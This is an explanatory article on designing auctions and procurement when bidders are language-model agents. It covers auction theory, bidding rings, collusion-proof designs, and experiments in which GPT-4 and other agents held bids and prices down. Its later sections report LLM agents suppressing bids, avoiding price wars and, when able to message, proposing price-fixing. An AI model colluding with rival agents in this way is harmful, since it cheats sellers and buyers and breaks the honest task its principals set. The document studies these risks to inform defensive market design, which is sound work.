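# Designing auctions and procurement when the bidders are language model agents

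## Auctions, collusion and bidders that are language models

In an auction, a seller sells something to whoever offers the most for it, or a buyer buys something from whoever will supply it for the least. Governments use auctions to sell radio spectrum and mineral rights and to award public contracts, and search engines use them to sell advertising space, according to *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for the economics prize awarded to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson.

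An auctioneer usually does not know what the bidders would pay and relies on competition between them to find out. Bidders would often do better as a group by bidding less, so auction designers choose rules partly to make that hard. They designed the existing rules with people and firms in mind. Companies are now building software agents that choose bids by prompting a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which generates text in response to text. These agents might keep their bids low without agreeing to, and it is not clear that the existing rules would stop them.

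### The formats

Take three people who want the same painting. It is worth 10 to Ada, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cleo.

- In a first-price auction everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. If Ada bids 7, Ben 6 and Cleo 4, Ada pays 7.
- In a second-price auction the bids are also sealed and the highest still wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their full values, Ada wins and pays 8.
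- In an ascending clock auction the price rises in steps and bidders say whether they stay in. Cleo leaves at 5, Ben leaves at 8, and Ada gets the painting for about 8. The English auction of the salerooms is a close relative in which the bidders call out the prices.
- In a descending or Dutch auction the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. If Ada stops it at 7, she pays 7. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way.
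- In a reverse auction the bidders are suppliers and the lowest acceptable bid wins. Suppose three builders could do a job at costs of 5, 8 and 10. If all three bid their costs under second-price rules, the cheapest builder wins and receives 8. Under first-price rules the winner receives its own bid, so it will ask for more than its cost.

In all of these the auctioneer can set a reserve price, the worst price it will accept.

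*Engineering Simplicity* (2026), an experiment with three LLM bidders, used 50-cent steps in its clock auction and did not tell bidders when a rival had left. With this design, the clock auction had the same rule for who wins and what they pay as the sealed second-price auction, but bidders had to decide repeatedly whether to stay instead of naming one number.

### Private and common values

Ada's 10 is a private value if nothing Ben or Cleo knows could change it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its summary of the prize for general readers, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where what the dinner is worth to you does not depend on what others would pay.

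Drilling rights are different because the oil in the ground is worth roughly the same to every company, and each company has only an estimate of that value. Suppose three companies estimate the value of a tract at 10, 8 and 5, but it is really worth 7.5. If each bids its estimate in a second-price auction, the company that bid 10 wins, pays 8 and loses 0.5. It won because it was the most optimistic, which is known as the winner's curse. Even if each company's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is too high on average.

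A sensible bidder for a common value therefore bids below its estimate, and there is nothing collusive about that. Most real auctions mix private and common values. For the mixed case, Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982 that an English auction raises at least as much on average as a second-price auction, which in turn raises at least as much as a first-price one. Bidders who watch rivals drop out learn something about the rivals' estimates and have less reason to be timid. (The same view of rivals is useful to anyone trying to collude, so this advantage may come at a price.)

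### What a competitive bidder bids

To call a bid too low, you need to know what a competitive bid would have been. This is easy in a second-price auction with private values, because bidding your true value is a dominant strategy: it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the rivals do. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general condition:

uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

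Here θᵢ is bidder i's true value, θᵢ′ is any other value it might report, θ₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports, F turns the reports into a winner and payments, and uᵢ is bidder i's gain. The inequality must hold for every possible set of reports.

Ada's case shows why. If she bids 10, she wins whenever the highest rival bid, m, is below 10, and she gains 10 − m. Bidding 9 instead changes nothing when m is below 9, since she still wins and pays m, or when m is above 10, since she loses either way. When m is between 9 and 10, the lower bid makes her lose an auction she would have gained from winning. At m = 9.5, for example, she misses a gain of 0.5. Bidding 11 changes the result only when m is between 10 and 11, and then she wins at a loss. Ada therefore doesn't need to forecast what Ben and Cleo will do. This argument covers only a single auction. If the same three people meet every week, it fails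 because a bid today can change what the others do next week.

A first-price auction has no dominant strategy, because a bidder's best bid depends on how its rivals bid. A lower bid saves money if it wins but is less likely to win. The standard benchmark is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder gains by changing only its own. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) derive the equilibrium for n bidders whose private values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In that equilibrium, each bidder bids (n−1)/n of its value.

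Suppose all of Ada's rivals do this, and Ada, with value v, bids z. A given rival bids less than z if its own value is below nz/(n−1), which happens with probability nz/(n−1). Ada has to beat all n−1 of them, so her expected gain is

(nz/(n−1))ⁿ⁻¹ × (v − z)

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives (n−1)(v − z) = z, so z = (n−1)v/n. Economists call the gap between value and bid "shading". It is half the value with two bidders and a tenth with ten.

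If values can fall anywhere from 0 to 12, the same fractions apply, and Ada, Ben and Cleo bid 6.67, 5.33 and 3.33. The seller gets 6.67, against 8 in the second-price auction, but the difference is due to these particular values. Over many draws, the highest of three values averages 9, so the winning bid averages two-thirds of that, or 6. The second-highest value, which the winner pays in a second-price auction, also averages 6. William Vickrey proved this revenue equivalence in 1961 for bidders who are alike, do not mind risk and have independent private values.

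In a reverse auction, the bidders are sellers and the lowest bid wins. If the builders' costs can fall anywhere from 0 to 12 and the buyer will pay at most 12, the builder with a cost of 5 bids 7.33.

So a bid of 6.67 from a bidder with a value of 10 is competitive in this first-price auction but far too low in the second-price one. An outsider who sees only the first-price bids cannot tell whether they are too low without knowing roughly how many bidders there are and how widely their values vary. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) avoids this problem by giving two LLM bidders the same value. With no private information, both bid the full value or a cent less in the equilibrium of a single auction, so lower bids need another explanation.

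### Why bids can be too low

Bid suppression means bidding less competitively than in the equilibrium of a single auction, with lower bids in a sale or higher bids in procurement. The term covers any cause, including collusion.

Explicit collusion works through communication or agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben form a bidding ring before the second-price auction, and Ben doesn't bid. Ada now pays Cleo's bid of 5 instead of Ben's 8, and she and Ben can share the 3 she saves.

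Tacit collusion requires repetition but no agreement. For example, two bidders might meet every day in a first-price auction for an item worth 10 to each of them. Without communicating, both have come to bid 5, and each wins half the time, for an average profit of 2.5 a day. Either could bid 5.01 tomorrow and make almost 5, but if it expects the other to respond by bidding 10 from then on, it expects no profit after that. If a bidder values each day's profit at a fraction d of the previous day's, bidding 5 forever is worth 2.5/(1 − d), which is more than a single profit of 5 whenever d is above one half. The expected response then keeps both bids at 5.

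Bidders, whether human or software, may also bid poorly because they have too small a budget, misread the rules, make arithmetic errors or follow instructions that make them timid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) attributes the value that small reasoning models lose in bidding to four causes, puts upper and lower bounds on the part due to arithmetic errors, and checks separately for artifacts of the test protocol. Hiding rivals' bids may weaken tacit collusion, but it will not correct an agent's arithmetic errors.

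Much of the research uses the looser term "algorithmic collusion". Fish and colleagues adopt a definition from Abada and three co-authors, under which algorithmic collusion occurs whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to. This includes tacit collusion, but also a good deal of accidental suppression, so a finding of algorithmic collusion in this sense is not enough to conclude that the bidders were responding to each other.

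### What an LLM bidder consists of

The language model itself is usually an off-the-shelf product. Much of what turns it into a bidder is the text that surrounds it. The auction agents that Fish and colleagues built on GPT-4 are a good specimen. Before each of 300 auctions, the software put together a prompt containing:

- instructions in lay language, with the top priority being to "maximize the user's profit in the long run"
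- the value of the item to this bidder
- a record of the last 100 auctions, with the agent's own bids, wins, payments and profits, plus the winning bid when it had lost and the lowest bid that would have won when it had won
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model had written in the previous round.

The model then explained its reasoning, rewrote the notes and named a bid, and a script picked the number out of the text.

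The agent needs notes because each call to the model starts with no memory of earlier calls. In a simpler task, setting prices for a monopolist, the agent settled on the best price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 when the experimenters wiped both files between rounds.

A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each next word. Fish and colleagues left it at 1, the default. At that setting, the same prompt can produce different bids, so a single run is weak evidence of how the model tends to bid.

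The agents in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) see only ten past rounds, along with their role as buyer or seller, the reserve prices and the name of the auction mechanism, and they must briefly justify each bid. In *Market-Bench* (2026), LLM retailers bid for suppliers' stock by submitting only quantities and prices in a fixed format, with no prose. The written justifications in the energy market could help someone work out later why an agent bid low, though a model's stated reasons don't always reflect what produced the bid.

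It helps to compare this with older bidding software. Q-learning is a trial-and-error algorithm. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of what each possible bid earns in each situation, usually picks the bid with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. After each auction it corrects the entry for the bid it just made:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + γ × best Q in the next situation)

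The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The table starts with no information about auctions, so the algorithm needs long and costly training, and competitors can exploit it once it is running. In economists' simulations of first-price auctions, Q-learning bidders ended up with collusive bids, but these drawbacks made many people doubt that firms would ever use Q-learning in practice.

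A pacing algorithm adjusts bids to make a budget last. Say an advertiser values a click at $10 and the software is bidding 80% of value, or $8. If it has spent most of the day's budget by noon, it drops to 60% and bids $6. If spending then falls behind schedule, it raises its bids again. The algorithm doesn't need to predict what rivals will do. Because of pacing, an auctioneer can see bids well below value from an advertiser who is simply running out of money.

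An LLM bidder needs no training period because the vendor has already trained the model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it some knowledge of markets. Fish and colleagues asked fresh pricing agents with no market data whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and got "Yes" 20 times out of 20 under both sets of instructions they tried. Textbook auction theory and the history of cartels are also public. When asked whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, GPT-4 said it would not and called price-fixing illegal and unethical. It is unknown whether training on text about cartels makes a model more likely to collude. Fish and colleagues think it plausible, but nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular training documents.

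The other big difference is that the wording of the instructions affects what the agents do. Two groups of auction agents had almost identical instructions, but one group was reminded that lower bids mean lower payments and the other that higher bids win more often. Agents with the first reminder often bid well below their value for the item, while those with the second bid roughly their full value. The effects of wording are hard to predict. When the experimenters told pricing agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, which in theory should undermine tacit collusion, prices hardly moved and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

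Some evidence, however, suggests that instructions matter less than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models haggled over second-hand goods for 69 of the company's employees. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysts adjusted for the sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model did have a significant effect. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up with books, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. These results may not conflict with the auction results, because "negotiate hard" describes a style, whereas a reminder about lower payments points the agent to a particular strategy and is repeated in each of 300 rounds.

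### How far LLM agents set prices and bids in 2026

Firms have started to use generative AI to set prices. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among several airlines that have adopted such tools, along with Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. These systems price goods and tickets but do not bid in auctions.

There is less public evidence about bidding. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, from November 2026, reports that developers are building LLM agents to bid, price and negotiate in online markets. It also mentions deployed agents, companies that run a vendor's bidding agent, and platforms that host other people's agents. These agents set a bid for each keyword, campaign or high-value listing, not each time an ad is shown, so they can take seconds to make each choice. The paper's measurements come from an experiment that uses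 closing prices from eBay, not from agents bidding on eBay.

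## Decide what kind of collusion the auction must withstand

No auction format resists every kind of collusion. Members of a bidding ring have good reason to cheat one another in a first-price auction if they meet only once, but much less if they meet every week. Some designs defeat a ring whose members keep secrets from each other but may fail if one program bids for all of them. So before choosing the rules, an auctioneer has to decide which colluders to plan for, considering how often the bidders meet, whether they can pay each other, and who controls the bids. The standard theory applies only partly to LLM bidders.

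### Why rings hold together in some formats

Ada and Ben's ring in the second-price auction worked because Ben stayed out, so Ada paid only Cleo's 5 despite bidding her full 10. Ben can't gain by breaking the agreement. To win, he has to bid above 10, and then he pays 10 for a painting worth 8 to him. If he bids 9, he still loses and only raises Ada's price. Nobody needs to enforce the agreement, because Ada's high bid makes cheating pointless and costs her nothing.

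In a first-price auction, Ada gains from the ring only if she lowers her own bid. Suppose she knows Cleo will never go above 5, so she bids 5.01. Ben, who values the painting at 8, can then bid 5.02 and win it at a profit of 2.98. Ada can keep him out only by bidding about 8. She would have bid that without the ring if she knew Ben's value, so the ring has gained nothing.

Robinson's *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (1985) found that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays its own bid. It suggested this may be why sellers so often choose the sealed kind. Marshall and Marx's *Bidder collusion* (2006) sets out the same reasoning for sealed second-price auctions.

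The result shows that a ring can hold together in an ascending auction, not that it will. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, restate Robinson's model and point out that the ascending auction has many equilibria, including ones in which the ring falls apart. Ben loses nothing in the auction itself by staying in up to 8, and he wins the painting if Ada drops out by mistake before then. In their experiment, students made a non-binding agreement to let one person bid, and somebody broke it in 68% of English auctions and 92% of first-price ones.

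### How a ring shares the gain

A ring also has to find out which member values the item most, and members may lie about that. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, interviewed ring members and the auctioneers who fight them. (One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had yet to attend an auction without a ring.) Their model of a ring in a second-price auction relies on an outside organiser who runs a "knockout" beforehand:

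1. The organiser pays every member the same fixed sum.
2. Each member privately reports a value to the organiser.
3. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction, and the others stay out.
4. If that member wins, it pays the auctioneer the auction price. It also pays the organiser the difference between that price and the second-highest report in the ring, if the report is higher.

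With Ada and Ben in the ring, Ada pays 5 to the seller and 3 to the organiser. Her total of 8 is what she would have paid without a ring, so she has no more reason to misreport her value than in an ordinary second-price auction. Her gain from the ring is the fixed sum, which the organiser sets to break even on average.

Suppose values can fall anywhere from 0 to 12 and there is no reserve price. A ring of two saves money only when the outsider has the lowest of the three values. That happens one time in three, and the saving then averages 3. The expected saving is therefore 1, so each member gets 0.5, and the seller's average revenue falls from 6 to 5. If the outsider joins as well, the ring gets the painting for nothing and each member's fixed sum rises to 2. Graham and Marshall proved more generally that, for a given reserve price, each member does better the larger the ring. Rings therefore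 have an incentive to recruit serious rivals. The seller's best reply is a reserve price that rises with the size of the ring. Graham and Marshall left open what happens when two members form a ring within the ring and report only the higher of their values, which apparently does happen.

All this depends on members being able to pay each other. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares rings with and without side payments. A ring with side payments in effect re-auctions the item among its members. Without them, the ring can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid and let the seller's tie-break pick the winner. If Ada, Ben and Cleo tie and the seller draws lots, the winner's value for the painting is 7.67 on average, instead of 10. The ring loses part of its gain, but the seller doesn't recover it because the price is just as low.

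Standard auctions also fail to protect the seller from a ring that can't make side payments. Che, Condorelli and Kim (2018) found in *Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions* that, outside a special case, such bidders can coordinate to their common advantage in both the efficient auction and the one that raises the most revenue.

Marshall and Marx asked whether the ring can submit its members' bids or only recommend them, a distinction that matters a good deal for software. In a second-price auction, a ring that only recommends bids can still end all competition among its members. In a first-price auction it can't, because a member in Ben's position will ignore the recommendation. The ring must then sometimes have a second member bid just below the designated winner, so pairs of nearly equal bids are a warning sign, especially when both bids lose. In 43 of 434 sealed-bid timber sales by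 the US Forest Service, Marshall and Marx found two bids within 1% of each other and at least 20% above the reserve price. They treat this only as a reason to investigate, since the bids may have an innocent explanation.

*Bidder collusion at first-price auctions* (Lopomo, Marx and Sun, 2011) reached a stronger result for simple settings, that a ring which cannot control its members' bids gains nothing from a first-price auction. Small changes to the setting can undo this result. Marshall and Marx give an example with coarse bid steps in which private, randomised bid recommendations raise the ring's profit, because a member who receives a low recommendation cannot tell how high its partner will bid.

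A ring that submits the bids itself can end internal competition in a first-price auction too, provided members expect more from joining than from competing. A member can spoil this by entering another bid under an alias. If the auctioneer announces who won, the ring can make payments depend on the winner's identity, and it can then end internal competition just by recommending bids to its members. Marshall and Marx advise auctioneers who worry mainly about collusion to use first-price auctions, keep the results private where possible, and store losing bids as well as winning ones.

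### When the same bidders meet again

Repetition weakens the case for first-price auctions. The argument about the two bidders who held their bids at 5 extends to any number. Suppose n bidders all value an item at v, and the seller offers one like it in every round at a reserve price of r. Without any agreement, they have all come to bid r, and the seller breaks the tie at random. Each bidder then expects to earn (v − r)/n per round. With future profits discounted by d per round as before, continuing like this is worth

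(v − r)/n × (1 + d + d² + …) = (v − r)/(n(1 − d))

A bidder who offers a cent more than r wins for certain and takes almost the whole of v − r. In every later round the others bid v, which leaves nothing to earn. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

(v − r)/(n(1 − d)) ≥ v − r, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two bidders, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. The term v − r cancels out, so in this model a higher reserve price reduces the colluders' profits without making their arrangement less stable.

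Taking turns is harder to sustain than drawing lots. A bidder who has just won must wait n − 1 rounds for its next turn, so the condition becomes dⁿ⁻¹ + dⁿ ≥ 1. d must then be at least 0.62 with two bidders and 0.86 with five.

In a second-price auction, the same bidders can collude without being patient. The designated winner bids v, so a cheat would have to pay v to win and would earn nothing even in that round. Marshall and Marx show that a ring with payments before each sale can suppress its internal competition in every round, however little its members care about the future. In the first-price version with secret results, a ring that can only recommend bids cannot suppress competition in every round. A member who expected to win but lost doesn't know whether an outsider or another member outbid it, so the ring will sometimes have to punish members who did nothing wrong.

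The 1 − 1/n threshold gives little protection if auctions are frequent. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's has a weekly d of about 0.998, so by the formula, several hundred bidders could collude. That is hard to believe, but it suggests that impatience isn't the main obstacle to collusion in a weekly or daily auction. The bidders must first arrive at the same low bid without talking, and then notice when somebody departs from it.

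### Auctions built to be collusion-proof

Some economists have tried to design rules that make collusion unprofitable. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, started from the fact that colluders hide information from each other as well as from the auctioneer, so a ring has to spend money to get its members to tell it the truth. In their model with two agents, the buyer could use this cost to prevent collusion at no expense to itself, as long as one agent's private information revealed nothing about the other's. When the two were correlated, preventing collusion cost the buyer money. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, studied a public good rather than an auction and showed that the best collusion-proof rules give up some efficiency.

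*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extended the result that preventing collusion need not cost the auctioneer anything to a much wider class of cases. In its example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In a second-price reverse auction without collusion, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

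In Che and Kim's alternative, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the supplier with the *higher* bid, which acts as prime contractor and pays the lower bidder its bid to do the work. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The buyer pays 0.667, the prime contractor keeps 0.067, and the cheaper supplier gets 0.6 for a job that costs it 0.3. The suppliers have nothing to gain from rigging the bids, because the buyer's payment doesn't depend on them and the cheaper supplier already does the work. The buyer could get the same result by giving the job to a consortium of the suppliers for 2/3.

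On average the buyer pays no more than under honest competition, but the risk shifts to the suppliers. If both have costs above 2/3, which happens one time in nine, together they are certain to lose money. Suppliers who compare costs before signing up will refuse in those cases. Che and Kim acknowledge this gap. They also assume that suppliers don't mind risk and that everyone knows how costs are distributed. A buyer who is wrong about the distribution will set the payment too high or too low. If the agents' information is correlated, the method needs at least three agents.

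In later work, *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, Che and Kim (2009) allowed bidders to collude on whether to take part. The seller can still do as well as without collusion if at least one bidder stays out of the ring, there are several rings, or the best collusion-free auction would sometimes leave the item unsold. Otherwise, according to the 2007 working-paper version, the best design sometimes refuses to sell to any of the colluding bidders, and the seller loses those sales.

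In 2005, Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline set a stricter test, which requires that no group of bidders can raise its combined gain by misreporting, even if its members can pay each other. They found that essentially only take-it-or-leave-it prices fixed in advance pass this test. If Ben's bid affects what Ada pays, as in a second-price auction, Ada can pay Ben to change it. Ruling this out for every possible pair means that nobody's price can depend on anybody's bid. Goldberg and Hartline recovered more of the benefits of an auction by letting the guarantee fail with a small probability.

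With three bidders whose values fall anywhere from 0 to 12, the best posted price is about 7.56. It leaves the painting unsold one time in four and raises 5.67 on average. That is less than the 6 that a second-price auction without a reserve raises from honest bidders, but more than the 5 it raises when two bidders form a ring. A ring facing the posted price can still choose which member takes the painting, but it cannot push the price down.

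A related test, *group strategy-proofness*, leaves out side payments and requires only that no group of bidders can gain by misreporting together. According to *Collusion-proof and fair auctions*, non-trivial auctions can pass this test and treat all bidders alike if values come from a finite list, but not if values can fall anywhere in an interval.

Posted prices and the fixed payment of 2/3 have an advantage that their inventors were not looking for. What the auctioneer pays or receives per transaction doesn't depend on the bids, so it doesn't matter why the bids are bad. An LLM agent that misreads the rules or copies last week's low bid does no more damage to the price than a conspirator. (It can still lead to the wrong supplier doing the work.)

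### Which assumptions survive LLM bidders

Each result holds only under particular conditions.

| Result | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| Rings are stable in ascending auctions and unstable in first-price ones | One sale; ring members know each other's values |
| The knockout reveals the ring's highest value | An organiser who can collect payments; independent private values; members who know who is in the ring |
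| A ring that only recommends bids cannot end internal competition in a first-price auction | Independent private values; results stay secret |
| Tacit collusion holds if d ≥ 1 − 1/n | Endless repetition; equal values; bidders notice cheating and punish it for good |
| A fixed payment removes the gain from rigging bids | Suppliers decide separately whether to take part; they don't mind risk; everyone knows how costs are distributed |
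| A ring cannot lower a posted price | The seller doesn't cut the price after past refusals |

**One sale.** Assuming a single sale is reasonable for one large contract, whoever does the bidding, but wrong for most of the settings in which companies would want an LLM agent, such as keyword advertising or routine purchasing. It is also unclear what d means for software. An LLM bidder's patience depends on its instructions and how the model interprets them. Since Fish and colleagues' pricing agents barely reacted to an instruction to be impatient, an auctioneer shouldn't count on impatience to break up tacit collusion.

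**Enforceable side contracts.** The agents in the auction experiments described so far could submit bids but could not send each other money, so at most they could behave like McAfee and McMillan's ring without side payments. The companies that run them can pay each other. According to *Collusion through communication in auctions*, the theory implies that a ring that meets only once needs substantial means of enforcing its agreement. People seem to need less enforcement than that. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Agranov and Yariv in which talking beforehand lowered bids only a little, but very low prices became common once bidders could also send each other money after the auction, although nothing forced them to pay. So once agents can spend money, it would be risky to rely on the lack of enforceable contracts between them to prevent collusion.

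Two companies that run separate copies of the same model don't share their values by default, because each copy sees only its own prompt. But if rivals hand their bidding to one service that can see all of their values and submits all of their bids, that service would have everything Marshall and Marx's strongest ring has, and it wouldn't need a knockout to find the highest value. First-price rules would not stop it from colluding. Che and Kim's fixed payment would not stop it either if the service also decided who takes part, because it would know when both costs were above 2/3. A real service might not use its position this way, but an auctioneer can at least ask bidders who runs their agents.

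**Independent bidders.** The theory usually assumes that values are independent, and it always assumes that bidders make their own decisions. Copies of one model can have independent values and still make similar decisions. Suppose two copies both bid 5 for an item worth 10, and one considers bidding 5.01. If the other stays at 5, the higher bid raises the first copy's expected profit from 2.5 to about 5. If both raise their bids, they still split the wins, but the winner pays a cent more. If the copies move together half the time, the one-off expected profit from cheating falls from about 5 to about 3.75. Agents that review their records would find that raising a bid had gained them less than the theory predicts. None of the theorems above covers this case, and its importance depends on how often copies actually make the same decisions.

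**Known identities.** Graham and Marshall assume that ring members know who belongs and the auctioneer doesn't. If only some bidders collude, Che and Kim's 2006 design requires the auctioneer to identify at least two ring members, because those two carry the payment risk for everyone else. An ordinary bidder register lists companies, so the auctioneer would not learn from it that four of them use the same vendor, or that two bidders are really one company. False names can hurt a ring as well as the auctioneer, as the alias problem shows.

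### LLM bidders may be poor conspirators

The theory also assumes that colluders work out the best arrangement, stick to it, notice cheating and punish it. An LLM bidder may fail at any of these. Some models may turn down an open invitation to join a ring, as GPT-4's answer about cartels suggests, though tacit collusion needs no invitation. An agent whose software wipes its notes may not remember who cheated. A rival also can't tell random variation in an agent's bids from cheating.

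A small extension of the repeated-auction model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose each bidder accidentally bids above r with probability e in every round, and any such slip sets off permanent competition. Ignoring the money that changes hands in the slip itself, the condition becomes roughly

d × (1 − e)ⁿ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Even with perfectly patient bidders, the arrangement lasts only if slips are rare enough. Two bidders can each slip up to 29% of the time, five about 4%, and ten about 1%. Bidders who went back to bidding r a while after a slip could tolerate more mistakes, but they would also punish deliberate cheating less.

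Rings in second-price auctions are vulnerable to a different mistake because they rely on the designated winner bidding its full value. If Ada's agent wrongly shades its bid to 7, as it might in a first-price auction, Ben can bid 8, win and pay only 7.

An agent that is bad at colluding may also compete badly, because the confusion that breaks up a ring can produce low bids even when there is no ring. When bidders are error-prone, auctions with few of them deserve the most worry, because a strict tacit arrangement would probably collapse by accident among ten bidders but could survive many mistakes among two or three.

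## Check whether language model bidders hold their bids down

LLM bidders sometimes hold their bids down without communicating, at least when there are only a few of them. It is less clear how much of this is tacit collusion, because most experiments lack the tests that would distinguish it from poor bidding. When the bidders can send each other messages, many propose fixing prices outright.

### Two bidders who cannot talk

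In March 2024, Fish and colleagues tested each of their two reminders in 12 runs of 300 first-price auctions between a pair of GPT-4 agents. The item's value to both agents, v, was 1, 3.2 or 10, each in a third of the runs, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers.

Agents whose prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 0.115v each, or 0.23v together per auction, so the seller received about 0.77v. Agents whose prompt stressed that higher bids win more often made 0.006v each, which left the seller almost 0.99v. In the equilibrium of a single auction, the seller would get v or a cent less.

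So one clause in the bidders' instructions cut the seller's revenue by more than a fifth. The agents still made far less than the most they could have made as a pair, which was 0.5v each if both had bid zero and split the wins.

The second group had the same model, rules and feedback and bid about right, so GPT-4 was able to bid competitively in this auction, and inability doesn't explain the first group's low bids. The cause could be tacit collusion, but an agent whose prompt says that low bids are profitable may just be following that hint. Each agent also knew its own value but not its rival's, and bidding around half your own value against one such rival can be ordinary shading. Shading would explain low bids in the first few rounds, but it is a weak explanation after 200 rounds of feedback, unless the agent stopped experimenting as soon as it found a bid that made money.

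Bidding software can also get stuck at low bids without any threat of retaliation. Fish and colleagues copied their setting from Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, whose Q-learning bidders held their bids down in first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace this to how the algorithm learns which higher bids are worth making, and not to a strategy of punishing rivals. (In simulated reverse auctions, Q-learning suppliers that reached high prices do seem to have learned to punish.)

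### Whether the agents fear a price war

Fish and colleagues looked harder for a cause in a pricing game, where two sellers offer similar products and the more expensive one loses some, but not all, of its customers. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92.

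The experiment had 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two prompts. One prompt included the statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and it led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The other prompt only repeated the importance of long-run profit, and it led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Prices stayed high when the experimenters added random shocks to demand.

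To find out whether fear of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation:

1. They reset a finished run to a point between periods 2 and 13.
2. They replaced the agent's plans with a sentence from another run that advised against starting a price war, and wiped its file of insights.
3. They let the agent set its price again and compared the result with the original price.

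Over 3,024 of these restarts, the implanted sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. In another 4,032 restarts, sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. This shows that what an agent writes about price wars affects what it charges. Wiping the insights can't explain the difference, because the experimenters did that in both sets of restarts.

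The effect is small, though, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Of those, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The implanted warning raised prices by only 0.020 for agents with the profit-focused prompt, against 0.058 for agents with the other prompt. Fish and colleagues therefore suspect that the profit-focused agents were avoiding price wars without saying so. That is plausible, but those agents' prices may also have had less room to rise.

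Fish and colleagues also checked whether agents follow a rival's price. Under the profit-focused prompt, when a rival charged 10 cents less, the agent charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and part of that cut persisted. Under the other prompt, the agent charged about a fifth of a cent less. They say this is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

The agents cut their prices when their rivals did, which is consistent with punishment but also with having no scheme at all. When products are similar but not identical, a seller that cares only about today's profit also cuts its price when its rival does. In this demand model, the most profitable reply to a 10-cent cut from the competitive price is a cut of about 4 cents. The agents cut by less than that, so the price data alone don't show that they were punishing anyone. The implantation test is better evidence because it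 changes the agent's reasoning and leaves the market as it was.

In theory, moderately patient sellers should set prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) analyses a similar game in which sellers may differ in patience, as agents built on different models might, and proves that they need more patience to sustain a higher price. In the repeated first-price auction with equal values, by contrast, the patience needed does not depend on the size of the colluders' profit.

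### A Dutch auction with more bidders

In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) simulated repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform posts payouts and LLM bidders choose when to accept, without communicating. If the payout rises until a bidder accepts it, the bidders as a group gain by waiting.

Bidders can sustain this waiting for the same reason they can sustain low bids in a repeated first-price auction. A bidder who accepts one step early takes nearly the whole profit, but only once if the others respond by accepting as soon as the payout covers their costs. If bidders with equal costs all wait for the same payout and the platform picks one of them at random, they need as much patience as in the first-price case, and they need more patience when there are more bidders.

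Tolety derives a closed-form threshold for collusion from a minimal model of the repeated auction. In the simulations, which used several language models, prices were above the competitive level in auctions with few bidders and returned to it as the number of bidders grew. Some bidders coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, in line with the incentives in the theoretical model. Tolety concludes that changing the market's structure can work better than limiting the bidders' capability. The theory of tacit collusion predicts this effect of adding bidders, but careless bidders could produce something similar, as the tests below show.

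### When the agents can send messages

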